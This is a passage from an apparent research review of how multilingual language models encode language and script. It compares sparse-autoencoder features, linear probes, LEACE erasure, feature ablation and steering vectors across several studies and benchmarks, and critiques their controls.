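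Most of this overlap probably comes from features for the content of the sentence, so the unrelated sentences are more informative about language. In the 27B model, two unrelated Serbian sentences overlapped by 0.21 whether or not they were in the same script, while Serbian and English sentences overlapped by only 0.16. Writing the Serbian in Latin letters barely increased its overlap with English. Some features therefore seem to be active on Serbian in either script and less often on English, as expected of a language feature.

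But the difference is small and comes from 30 groups of sentences. The last token could also contribute to all the overlaps if it is a full stop, which is the same in both scripts. Karne did not test whether changing the shared features affects the model's output.

The Serbian result and the low overlaps for romanized text can both be right because they concern different sets of features. SAE-LAPE excludes features that are active in many languages, including many of the features for meaning that make the Serbian sentences similar. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script and 73 are shared, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 73/127, or 0.57. If the features that SAE-LAPE would select as language-specific are all among the 27 unshared features in each script, the overlap between the selected lists is zero.

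The texts also differ. Gemma's training data probably includes plenty of Serbian in both alphabets, but much less Hindi in the spelling that a rule-based program produces. Applying SAE-LAPE to the two versions of Serbian would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of features and how much from the text.

### Probes and interventions for script

To test for script, researchers can keep the language fixed and change the letters. Gurgurov and colleagues trained script probes on 900 pairs of native and romanized sentences in Hindi and Arabic, using averaged activations from two Llama 3.1 and two Aya Expanse models. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from near chance in early layers to nearly perfect in later ones. The activations for the two versions of a sentence also became less similar with depth, and the distance between the average activations for each script grew relative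 to the spread around those averages.

The near-chance accuracy in early layers is surprising because Devanagari and Latin text share so few tokens that their average token embeddings should already be separable. The probe's training settings may have prevented it from finding this difference. In the Aya models, probes were accurate in most layers, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But overfitting raises accuracy only on the training sentences, so if the accuracy was measured on new ones, a simpler explanation is that the activations encode the script from the earliest layers.

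The script decoded from a model's activations can differ from the script the model is about to write. Gurgurov and colleagues passed intermediate activations through the model's output layer while it converted words from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the Latin-script fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in later layers before the final output. Other models and scripts showed the same pattern at varying rates. However, these readings are unreliable in intermediate layers and don't show that the Latin form plays a causal role.

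They then steered the output script by adding a vector at every layer, computed as the difference in mean activations between romanized and native-script text. The vector could switch Hindi and Arabic answers in either direction, but more reliably towards the native script. An average of the Hindi and Arabic vectors also turned answers in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and several other scripts into Latin letters. Steering in the opposite direction sometimes moved Polish to Cyrillic, Indonesian to Thai script and French to Arabic script, so the averaged vector seems to represent a broad contrast between Latin and non-Latin text. For languages other than Hindi and Arabic, they checked only the script, so the French answers that moved to Arabic script may no longer have been in French.

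To find where the script is selected in the model, Gurgurov and colleagues patched its attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They ran the same sentence in both scripts, copied one head's output from one run to the other, and measured how much this shifted the model toward native or Latin letters. A few heads in later layers strongly promoted Devanagari, while many heads each weakly promoted Latin letters.

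Patching the top five heads at every generated token switched the answers to all 70 romanized Hindi prompts to Devanagari. Patching them only at the first token switched 36%, and patching five random heads switched none. Patching the top five heads at every token also switched 77% of answers from Devanagari to Latin letters. Setting the top ten heads to zero switched only 20% of native-script answers to Latin letters, so the model has other ways to produce Devanagari. Patching the heads also switched the script for most of the other languages tested, including Russian and Greek.

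In this model, changing the script can also change the language. In one example, patching ten heads on a Marathi request for a short story, written in Devanagari, produced an answer in romanized Hindi that began "Ek baar ek chhote sa gav mein". Even without patching, a romanized version of the request led to an answer in romanized Hindi. This may be because the model was trained on much more romanized Hindi than romanized Marathi.

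### Changing the surrounding language

Deng and colleagues kept a word fixed and changed the language around it. They used GPT-4o to write five simple sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and then replaced the noun with its translation into other languages. They measured how strongly a language's SAE features activated on the noun, both at the end of the sentence and on its own.

In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish features activated weakly on French and Korean nouns presented alone. When a Spanish sentence came before these nouns, the Spanish features activated more strongly, though still less than on Spanish nouns, and the French and Korean features activated less on nouns in their own languages. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, as did tests with Japanese and Thai sentences.

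The Spanish features activate at different strengths on the same Korean token in different contexts, so they can't only be recognizing Spanish tokens. They also can't be simple detectors of Latin letters in the current token, because they were weak on French nouns alone, which use Latin letters, and increased on Korean nouns, which do not.

The features could still be responding to something narrower than Spanish, such as common Spanish words earlier in the sentence. When the noun appears alone, it is also the first word in the text, and models often process the first position differently, so a Korean noun after a Thai sentence would be a better baseline for the effect of Spanish.

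The Spanish features increased more on French nouns than on Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because French and Spanish are similar, but the two languages also share an alphabet and many similar words. Testing Vietnamese nouns would help separate these explanations, since Vietnamese uses Latin letters but is unrelated to Spanish.

The test also does not show whether the features track the input language or the output language, since both are usually Spanish after a Spanish sentence. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides some evidence for the output language by studying cases where a model unexpectedly switches to Chinese. In all five models tested, the Chinese feature's pre-activation value rose over the tokens leading up to the first Chinese token of the switch, so the rise seems to reflect the language the model was about to produce.

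Subtracting the Chinese direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an irrelevant language had almost no effect. The subtraction was at the final layer, where a direction can change the next-token probabilities directly. The rising values are also averages over cases that ended in a switch, so they don't measure how often the same rise occurs when the model stays in the original language.

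## Removing language information and seeing what breaks

The tests so far changed the text and recorded how probes and features responded. A removal test instead deletes the candidate language information from the activations while the model runs, and measures what gets worse. If the model becomes much worse at French and at nothing else, it probably relied on something the deletion removed. But different deletion methods remove different things, even when they start from the same SAE feature.

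### Zeroing a feature or ablating its direction

Zeroing an SAE feature subtracts only its own contribution, f d, while directional ablation, h′ = h − d(d · h), subtracts everything along d. Suppose a French feature has a strength of 8 on a token in a French contract. A legal vocabulary feature whose direction overlaps with d adds 2 along d, and the reconstruction error adds 1, for a total of 11. Zeroing the French feature lowers this to 3, while directional ablation lowers it to 0. In an English contract, where the French feature is inactive, zeroing it does nothing, but directional ablation still removes the 3 that come from the legal feature and the reconstruction error.

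Directional ablation therefore uses the SAE only as a source of directions. It doesn't use the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, so it would work just as well if the French feature had the right direction but were active on the wrong tokens. A successful ablation is evidence about the direction, but it doesn't show that the SAE isolated a French variable.

Directional ablation also removes information that absorption has moved into other features. On "le", the feature for French articles fires in place of the French feature, so zeroing the French feature would change nothing. Ablating the French feature's direction, however, would remove the French part of the article feature.

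When zeroing a feature has no effect, the model may still use the information. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which concerns factual knowledge rather than language identity, reports that zeroing features was ineffective and that they had to be set to negative values instead. But a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, so this is closer to steering than to removal.

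### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

One probe direction rarely contains all the language information, so researchers who start from probes usually remove several. One way is iterative null-space projection, the repeated removal that Kumar and colleagues criticized. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used removal to test behaviour. Their method, amnesic probing, compares a model's predictions before and after removing a property from its activations.

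The two-coordinate example from the theory section (a = z + n, b = n + e) shows that repeated projection can remove more than language information. Projecting out the first probe's direction leaves some language information. A second projection removes it, but because there are only two coordinates, this erases the whole activation, including the shared noise n, which a later layer might have used.

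LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues (2023), computes the removal in one step. For two languages it reduces to

h′ = h − Δ × [w · (h − μ)] / (w · Δ), with w = Σₓ⁻¹Δ

Here μ is the mean activation over both languages, Σₓ is their pooled covariance and Δ is the difference in means. The formula measures the language with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern Δ. In the example, it leaves b unchanged and replaces a with 0.99b. The new a contains no z but keeps nearly all of n. The mean squared change to the activation is about 1.01, compared with 2 for ordinary ablation along Δ, which sets a to zero.

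For k languages, LEACE removes k − 1 directions, or fewer if the languages' mean activations lie in a smaller subspace. No linear classifier can then recover the language labels from the data used to fit LEACE, and no other affine edit achieves this with a smaller average change to the activations. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the labels, and so might the model's own nonlinear layers.

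### Removing language from encoders

Researchers first applied such methods to encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text. In 2020, Gonen and colleagues used repeated projection on multilingual BERT. Other early work subtracted each language's average vector or removed a small subspace that contained most of the differences between languages.

More recent encoder studies find that language identity is easy to erase and that erasing it does little harm. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) studies models that match images with text in many languages. LEACE lowered a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance, but image-to-text retrieval changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as after removing the same number of random dimensions. Repeated projection was less efficient, since the classifier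 was still right 37 to 50% of the time after 128 dimensions had been removed. Retrieval for the low-resource languages again changed by at most 1.5 points.

Erasing language information can even improve performance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to text embeddings and then used them to find translations of sentences. F1 changed by less than 0.01 on more than half of the 28 tasks, and it never fell by more than 0.01. On one task it rose from 0.283 to 0.500. Sentences in the same language have similar embeddings partly because they share a language, which makes it harder to find the right match in another language.

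Neither task requires the models to write in a particular language, so it's not surprising that they could do without language information. Generating text, by contrast, requires choosing a language for every word.

### What survives in generative models

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, fitted LEACE to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, using 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages. After erasure, activations for new sentences in those languages no longer grouped by language, and translations of the same sentence were more similar than different sentences in one language. But sentences in six languages left out of the fitting still clustered somewhat by language, so LEACE had removed only part of their language information.

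They also found that an eraser can go out of date. When they trained Llama further and fitted LEACE again, the subspaces spanned by the old and new leading directions differed by an average angle of about 40 degrees. An eraser fitted to a base model may therefore miss much of the language information in a fine-tuned version. Their method adds the language component back before the model continues, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model generates text without it.

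In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested removal more directly in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built two kinds of language subspace from competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset) in eleven languages. One contains the main differences between the languages' average activations. The other contains the directions in which a single problem's activation most often moves when the problem is translated. They then projected these subspaces out of activations for MGSM, a separate set of 250 grade-school problems in the same languages.

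They tested two probes on the ablated activations. The frozen probe was trained on intact activations, and the retrained probe was trained on ablated ones. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after ten directions were removed at one middle layer. Chance accuracy is about 0.09.

| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | High-variance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
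| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.357 | 0.441 | 0.364 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.243 | 0.296 | 0.186 | 1.000 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0.946 | 0.925 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.337 | 0.494 | 0.291 | 1.000 |

The retrained probe scored 1.000 in all of these cases, and at least 0.997 at every layer, rank and strength tested, even with 100 directions removed. The frozen probe had failed because its direction was damaged, but a retrained probe could still identify the language from the activations almost perfectly.

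The high-variance directions come from a principal component analysis that used no language labels, yet removing them hurt the frozen probe about as much as removing the language subspaces did. A comparison with random directions alone would have made the language subspaces look special. In R1-Distill, the frozen probe did better with 100 translation directions removed (0.995) than with ten removed (0.925), so its score does not reliably measure how much language information was removed.

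Removing ten directions is enough to make the eleven language averages coincide on the MATH problems, but the averages on MGSM may not differ in exactly the same directions, so some language information can remain. A small remainder is enough for a new probe to identify the language. If two languages start out 20 standard deviations apart and the projection removes 80% of the gap, they are still 4 standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier is right about 98% of the time. The ten directions accounted for less than half of the squared change that translation caused in MGSM activations, though some of that change reflects wording and tokenization rather than language itself.

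Punglia and colleagues tested the probes on stored activations and did not pass the ablated activations on to later layers, so their results don't show whether the model uses the surviving information.

In a separate experiment, they edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the MGSM problems. The edits weakened the language component in the middle layers but strengthened it in the last ones, so the experiment was only partly a test of removal. Without an edit, the model answered 62.8% of the problems correctly and used the right language 99.8% of the time. The edit with the highest accuracy raised it to 65.8%, but only 80.6% of the answers were in the right language. The share of answers both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

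A gentler edit along a single direction raised that share to 64.2%. This edit was chosen from 37 configurations because it scored best on the same benchmark, so the gain may not hold on new problems.

Much of the improvement in accuracy could come from the model switching to a language in which it is better at mathematics. Punglia and colleagues got a similar trade-off without changing the activations. They left each problem in its own language but wrote the worked examples and the answer cue in English. GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by 6.5 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 77 points.

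### Ablating the top SAE features

The main SAE studies ablate one language at a time. Deng and colleagues took the two features with the highest ν for a language, ablated their directions at one layer, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss on text in that language and in others. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so halving p adds 0.69 to the loss.

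In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a language's features raised the loss on that language far more than on the others, and the size of the effect varied widely between layers. Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. Deng and colleagues left English out of these comparisons because it behaves differently from the other languages in most models.

Deng and colleagues also ablated the top two French features separately and together. In some layers, ablating both raised the loss on French text by much more than the sum of the separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. They conclude that a language's features are synergistic.

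Ablating two French features together can raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone, even if the features don't do different jobs that depend on each other. Suppose later layers add up the two contributions, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. Removing one unit from either feature then raises the loss by 1, but removing one unit from each raises it by 2² = 4. Two interchangeable copies of the same French signal would produce the same pattern, as would a model that performs well with a weakened signal but not with a missing one. In all these cases, a study that ablated only the top feature would underestimate how much the model relies on French information.

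Ablating the French features had almost no effect on the loss for Japanese text at any layer, but it noticeably raised the loss for Spanish text at some layers. Much of that increase comes from layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the six layers where the top two French and Spanish features overlap. The ablation showed that the model needed the shared direction for both languages.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B but chose the features differently, discarding those that are also active on random tokens. They selected the features on 100 sentences per language and measured the loss on 100 others. Ablating the top two features for Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese again raised the loss mainly on that language. The effects were generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese.

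A larger ablation effect in later layers doesn't necessarily mean that the language information is stronger there. After an early ablation, more layers remain that can rebuild the signal from whatever the ablation missed. Near the output, fewer layers remain to do this, and a direction can change the next-token probabilities almost directly.

English was the exception, since ablating its top two features left the loss nearly unchanged in most layers. The model needs information about when to write English, so these features probably carry little of it. The top English feature was barely active even on English text, and Wong and colleagues suggest that English is spread across many features.

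Their procedure subtracts the two projections one after the other, so when the features overlap, the second subtraction could reintroduce a component along the first direction. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and the activation still has a component of 5 along the second after the first subtraction, removing that component leaves −1.5 along the first. Projecting out the plane that contains both directions would avoid this.

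### Writing French and understanding French

Loss on French text measures only how well the model predicts the next French token. If an ablation moved half the probability of every French token to English words, the loss would rise by 0.69 per token even if the model understood the text as well as before. Deng and colleagues describe higher loss on French text as a loss of ability in French, but a shift like this could also cause it.

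*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) tests whether Gemma 3 can still produce, understand and translate individual languages when their features are suppressed. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on different mechanisms, and that such edits change the model's output without removing its knowledge.

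The result is good evidence that the feature matters for the output language. It is weaker evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms to understand and write French, because writing French may just be easier to disrupt than understanding it. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury damages one ability and spares another, so they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. The equivalent here would be a feature whose removal harms the model's understanding of French but not its ability to write it. Comprehension may also have survived because other features carry the same information about the input.

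"Language-specific" can therefore mean at least two things. In a selection score such as ν or SAE-LAPE, it means that a feature is active mainly on one language. After an ablation, it means that removing the feature's direction mainly harms performance in that language. So far, the evidence for such harm is mostly about producing the language. Neither meaning implies that a French-specific feature contains all of the model's information about French, or that it represents French rather than, say, common French words.

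### Controls for a removal study

The most common control is to compare the effect on the target language with the effect on others, but it's weaker than it looks. A French feature is chosen because it is strong on French text and weak elsewhere. Ablating it changes French activations a lot and others only a little, so French would probably suffer most even if the harm depended only on the size of the change.

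Comparing the result with a random removal of the same size addresses this problem. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), a study of grammatical errors, uses a design that language studies could copy. It runs each sentence three times with the SAE in place: once with no features changed, once with the candidate features set to zero, and once with an equal number of random features set to zero. Because the SAE is present each time, damage from imperfect reconstruction cancels out when the runs are compared.

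Ablating the same number of random features or directions doesn't guarantee an equally large change to the activation, though. If 125 of 262,000 features are active on a typical token, two random features will both be inactive about 99.9% of the time, and zeroing them then changes nothing. Random directions also tend to produce small changes. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, one random direction contains on average 0.04% of an activation's squared length. If a French direction contains 5%, the squared length of the change from ablating it is more than 100 times as large. A fairer control subtracts, at each token, a random vector of the same length as the part that the ablation removed. The high-variance directions that Punglia and colleagues used are another demanding comparison.

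The researcher should also read the model's output. Higher loss can come from a switch to English, repetition or nonsense, and these have different explanations. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, for example, the broken Hindi words were more informative than the perplexity figures.

Finally, a new probe trained on the ablated activations shows whether the language information is gone. If behaviour doesn't change and the new probe still succeeds, the model may be using the language information that remains. If behaviour doesn't change and no linear probe succeeds, as with the vision-language encoders, the task probably doesn't need linearly readable language information. If behaviour changes but the probe still succeeds, the model depended on the removed direction even though other directions also identify the language.

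The table shows which of these controls accompanied the main removal experiments.

| Study | Removed | Random removal | Check on behaviour | Language classifier after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Top two SAE directions | No | Loss, with other languages for comparison | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Top two SAE directions | No | Loss, with other languages for comparison | No |
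| Punglia and colleagues | Language subspaces | In the probe tests | Correct answers and output language | Almost perfect |
| *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* | LEACE directions | Yes | Image-to-text retrieval | At chance |

The SAE experiments show clear effects on particular languages but don't use random removals or new probes as controls. The probe-based experiments include both controls but don't test how a model writes without the erased information. None of these studies ablates a probe's direction and an SAE feature's direction in the same model and layer, so they can't show which method finds the direction that matters more.

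A fair comparison of probes and SAEs would remove the same number of dimensions with each method and report how much each removal changed the activations. It would also convert the probe's filter to a pattern, or use LEACE instead, before comparing the result with an SAE feature.

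## Steering the output language: direct comparisons

Steering studies compare the methods directly, which the removal experiments did not. They count how often each method's vector makes the same model write in the intended language.

### The CLaS-Bench results

*CLaS-Bench* is the broadest of these comparisons. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?", in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, which came from Google Translate. For each target language, the model receives all 70 questions in all 32 languages, or 2,240 prompts, and the benchmark tests whether the steering vector makes the model answer in the target language.

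The benchmark measures two things. Forcing is the share of answers that fastText identifies as the target language. For relevance, another language model, Qwen3-8B, rates each answer from 0 (unrelated or gibberish) to 2 (clearly related and coherent), with instructions to ignore which language it is in. The steering score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

score = 2 × forcing × relevance / (forcing + relevance)

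These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. The neuron method turns on the target language's LAPE neurons and turns off those of other languages.

| Method | Forcing | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
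| Probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference in means on SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 |

One question in 32 is already in the target language, so a vector with no effect still gets a forcing rate of about 3.1%. With a relevance of 90%, its score is 6.0. The probe scored between 5.6 and 6.3 on Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian and Kazakh, so its vectors for these languages had practically no effect. The SAE vectors for Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian and Swahili also had practically no effect.

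The two methods can also score low for opposite reasons. The principal-components vector often changes the language but ruins the answer, while the probe usually leaves the answer intact but fails to switch it to the target language.

The probe did better than the SAE vector on average, but the SAE vector did better on 13 of the 32 languages, including Ukrainian (69.7 against 13.5), Hindi (53.8 against 13.4) and Arabic (49.5 against 14.5). High scores on a few widely used languages, such as English (95.7), Chinese (92.3) and French (89.7), raise the probe's average considerably. For Greek, the SAE vector is a better choice than the probe (39.0 against 9.0), though difference in means reached 88.4.

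Difference in means scored above 90 on 19 languages, but a written instruction did better on Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Swahili and Slovak. On Georgian, the instruction in English scored 80.3 and difference in means scored 32.9, so the model can write Georgian but the vector often failed to make it do so. The benchmark used one layer and one steering strength for all languages, which may not suit the rarer ones.

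When prompted to "Respond in English," Llama did so only 3.7% of the time, barely more than the 3.1% expected with no intervention. Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, did so 89.1% of the time. On Aya, the English-language instructions scored 90.2 on average, language neurons 84.2, difference in means 83.1 and the probe 15.0. No public SAEs existed for Aya. Difference in means beat the probe by a wide margin in both models but beat prompting only in Llama.

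### Accurate probes that barely steer

The probes that steered so badly identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of Llama onward. As an explanation, *CLaS-Bench* suggests that supervised methods overfit to characteristics of their training data. The other possible explanation is covariance, since the probes' weights may point away from the difference in means because they also cancel noise.

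The amount of data makes ordinary overfitting unlikely. Each probe had about 4,100 parameters and 200,000 training activations. A linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can usually fit random labels on only about 8,000 independent points. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the effective number of examples is smaller than 200,000, but probably not 25 times smaller.

The two explanations also predict different accuracy on new text. An overfitted probe should do worse there than on its training text, while a probe that cancels noise should still identify the language almost perfectly, even though it steers badly. If the 99% figure comes from new text, it is strong evidence against overfitting.

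The way the probe failed also fits the covariance explanation. For Greek, forcing was 4.8% and relevance 87.9%, so steering barely changed the output. The probe and the difference in means both used layer 20 and a step of length 5. If the cosine similarity between their directions were 0.2, a step of 5 along the probe's direction would move the activation by only 1 along the difference in means. In the benchmark's sweep of layers and strengths, such small steps stopped working in later layers. In a sample answer to a Spanish question about stress, steering toward German with the probe's vector produced Spanish with a stray "und".

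Linear discriminant analysis, which computes Σ⁻¹Δ explicitly, did even worse than the probe. The covariance explanation predicts this, but the result is weaker support than it looks because overfitting could also explain it. The benchmark estimated the covariance matrix from 100,000 tokens per class, and inverting an estimated matrix magnifies errors in the directions where the activations vary least.

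Neither explanation alone accounts for the gap between English and Greek, since the probes had the same amount of data for both. Llama probably needs only a small push to switch to English, Chinese or French, and a larger one to switch to Greek, so a vector that points only partly in the right direction could be good enough for the first three languages.

Two experiments would help determine whether the problem is overfitting or covariance. The first is to train the probes on 10 million tokens, which should improve steering if the problem is overfitting but hardly change it if the problem is covariance. The second is to convert each probe's filter into a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, and steer with that. If the problem is covariance, the converted vector should steer nearly as well as the difference-in-means vector.

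### What the benchmark did not hold equal

Difference in means, the neuron method and the SAE vector used 10 million tokens per language, while each probe used only 200,000 activations. The extra data probably does not explain the result in favour of difference in means, because Wong and colleagues later got that method to work on Llama with only 100 sentence pairs per language. More data might still have helped the probe.

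The vectors also contrast different languages. To steer a Spanish question toward German, difference in means and the SAE vector both subtract Spanish as well as adding German. The probe's direction separates German from a mixture of other languages, so it isn't specifically designed to remove Spanish. Removal seems to matter, since the neuron method worked better when it turned off the other languages' neurons than when it only turned on the target's. Part of the lead over the probe may therefore come from using the source language.

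The SAE method had fewer layers to choose from because public SAEs for this model covered only layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. Of these, layer 25 worked best for steering.

*CLaS-Bench* also gives two different strengths for its best SAE setting at layer 25. The main text says 15.0, but the appendix that lists the settings behind the main results says 5.0. If the reported average of 42.3 comes from a strength of 5.0, it underestimates what the same vector could do. Anyone who repeats the comparison should test both strengths.

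### Why an SAE can only lose at this particular test

The SAE vector in the benchmark has a close mathematical relation to ordinary difference in means. Let Δ_f be the difference between the average feature strengths in the two languages. The decoder is linear, and its constant cancels in the subtraction, so decoding Δ_f gives the difference between the average rebuilt activations. Each rebuilt activation is ĥ = h − ε, where ε is the reconstruction error, and therefore

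W_dec Δ_f = Δ − (mean ε in the target language − mean ε in the source language)

If the SAE's errors had the same average in both languages, the decoded vector would be exactly Δ. Using all the features at once adds no information to difference in means and can only remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The SAE's low score in the benchmark reflects the language information left in the reconstruction error and the choice of layer and strength, so it doesn't show that individual SAE features are poor directions for steering. The strengths also aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark fixes the length of the step in feature space. A step of length 5 can become longer or shorter after decoding, depending on how much the feature directions reinforce or cancel each other.

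A sparse dictionary can offer an advantage only if the researcher selects some of its features and discards the rest.

### Filtering features with random tokens

Wong and colleagues propose a selection method called LangFIR, which needs text in the target language but none in any other. For French, it works as follows:

1. Take about 100 French sentences. For each one, make a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
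2. Run both sets through the model and the SAE at one layer, and average each feature's strength over the tokens of each sequence.
3. List the features with a nonzero average on nearly all the French sentences. The threshold is between 80% and 100% of sentences.
4. Make the same list for the random sequences, and remove every feature on it from the French list.
5. Multiply the average French strength of each remaining feature by its decoder direction and add up the results. If many features remain, the strongest ones may be enough.

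The random sequences contain no grammar or meaning, so a feature that is active on all of them probably has little to do with French. The features this step removes from Llama 3.1 8B include one that is active on 88% of all tokens and another that responds to headings and punctuation. The step removes nearly all the features on the French list and usually leaves fewer than five for each language. The strongest remaining feature for each of the five languages tested was active almost only on that language, with English again the exception.

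The filter may be one reason why English lacks a strong feature. A model's vocabulary contains many English words and word fragments, so a feature for English tokens would be active somewhere in almost every random sequence, and the filter would remove it.

The filter can also keep features for single words. A feature's average activation is above zero if it is active on even one token, so a feature for the French word "de" could pass on almost every French sentence. It would rarely be active on the random sequences, because any given word is unlikely to be drawn. LangFIR removes features of text in general, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining features represent French.

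To test the resulting vectors, Wong and colleagues asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, so the output language depended on the vector. They used 12 target languages and three datasets, FLORES+, WikiMatrix and Tatoeba. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. If 80% of outputs were in the right language and BLEU was 30, the score would be 24.

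| Model | LangFIR | Difference in means | Unfiltered SAE difference in means | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 22.7 |
| Average | 21.8 | 20.5 | 14.2 | 13.3 |

The unfiltered SAE vector performs nearly as well as difference in means on both Gemma models, as expected from the equation above when an SAE reconstructs the language difference well, but it fails on Llama. LangFIR steered Llama far better using the same family of SAEs, so the dictionary contained useful language directions, and the sum over all features must have included something that interfered with them.

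Filtering is essential to LangFIR's result. When Wong and colleagues skipped it on Llama and retuned the settings, accuracy fell by a factor of about 18 and the combined score by a factor of about 19. This is a harsher condition than the unfiltered SAE vector in the table, because LangFIR without its filter subtracts nothing, while the SAE vector subtracts the source language's average and so cancels much of what the languages share.

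Text can also serve as the filter in place of random tokens. Text from the other 11 languages raised the score on FLORES+ by 0.5 to 0.8 points in all three models. English text raised it by 0.7 points on Llama and 1.0 on the smaller Gemma model, but lowered it by 3.3 on the larger Gemma model. The main advantage of random tokens is that they require no data collection.

### How large LangFIR's lead is

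LangFIR's lead on Llama disappears once its zero scores are counted. On Tatoeba, its Llama vectors scored zero for Czech, Turkish, Chinese and Dutch, but the published average for each of these languages covers only the other two datasets. For Czech, for example, the three scores were 15.9, 24.0 and 0.0, which average 13.3, but the published average is 19.9.

With the zeros included, LangFIR averages 21.7 on Llama, slightly below the 22.2 for difference in means. Its average over all three models falls from 21.8 to 21.3, compared with 20.5 for difference in means. By dataset, LangFIR lost to difference in means on Tatoeba in two of the three models but won all the other comparisons.

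The failures were concentrated in particular languages. On WikiMatrix and Tatoeba, LangFIR's vectors for Llama produced Vietnamese in 2% of outputs and Dutch in at most 1%. Difference in means produced Dutch in more than 70%. The dictionary may lack a suitable direction for these languages, or the filter may discard it, whereas difference in means needs only some text in the language.

LangFIR's lead over difference in means is larger on Gemma 3 4B, but it may depend on steering strength. Wong and colleagues tested strengths for Gemma only in powers of ten, and settled on 10,000 for difference in means and 1,000 for LangFIR. At those strengths, difference in means produced the right language more often (85.3% against 72.2%), but its translations were worse (a BLEU of 27.1 against 34.9). In their tests on LangFIR, a vector that was too strong had the same effect, so a strength between 1,000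 and 10,000 for difference in means might have narrowed the gap. On Llama, they settled on the highest strength they tested for difference in means, so a higher one might have done better.

A few selected SAE features and the raw difference in means therefore steer about equally well on average. This is a good result for sparse dictionaries, since the SAE vector often uses only one or two features, but it does not show that they beat the simpler method. A single feature was enough for high scores on Llama, and the scores were stable with as few as 10 sentences in the target language.

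Wong and colleagues did not test a trained probe. The closest method they tested was linear discriminant analysis, which scored about the same as difference in means on Llama (22.7 against 22.2). In *CLaS-Bench*, it had scored far below difference in means on the instruction-tuned version of the same model (23.6 against 84.5).

The small dataset may explain this reversal. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions is hard to estimate from only 100 sentences per language, so the estimate is usually pulled toward a multiple of the identity matrix. The stronger this pull, the closer Σ⁻¹Δ comes to Δ. Discriminant analysis would then steer well because it no longer corrected much for covariance. The layers, strengths and tasks also differed. On the Gemma models, the method again did much worse than difference in means. How well discriminative directions steer therefore depends on how they are estimated,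 and a more strongly regularized probe might steer better than the ones in the benchmark.

Deng and colleagues' method combines the two kinds of tool. It uses the difference in means as the vector, but adds it only when the source language's top two SAE features are active. Wong and colleagues tested the method at one layer, whereas the original used three. It scored 22.6 on Llama, about the same as difference in means alone, and 9.0 and 10.8 on the Gemma models, well below difference in means alone. Checking the features first can only help if they are reliable, and the source language here was English, for which SAEs often lack a good feature.

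### When an instruction works better than a vector

Naming the target language in the prompt scored 30.8 on average in the translation test, more than any steering method. Wong and colleagues then gave the models a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in one of five other languages. They scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer. Prompting scored 10.8, below the 13.2 that models scored without steering or instruction, because the models nearly always answered in English despite the prompt. LangFIR scored 19.4 and difference in means scored 18.9.

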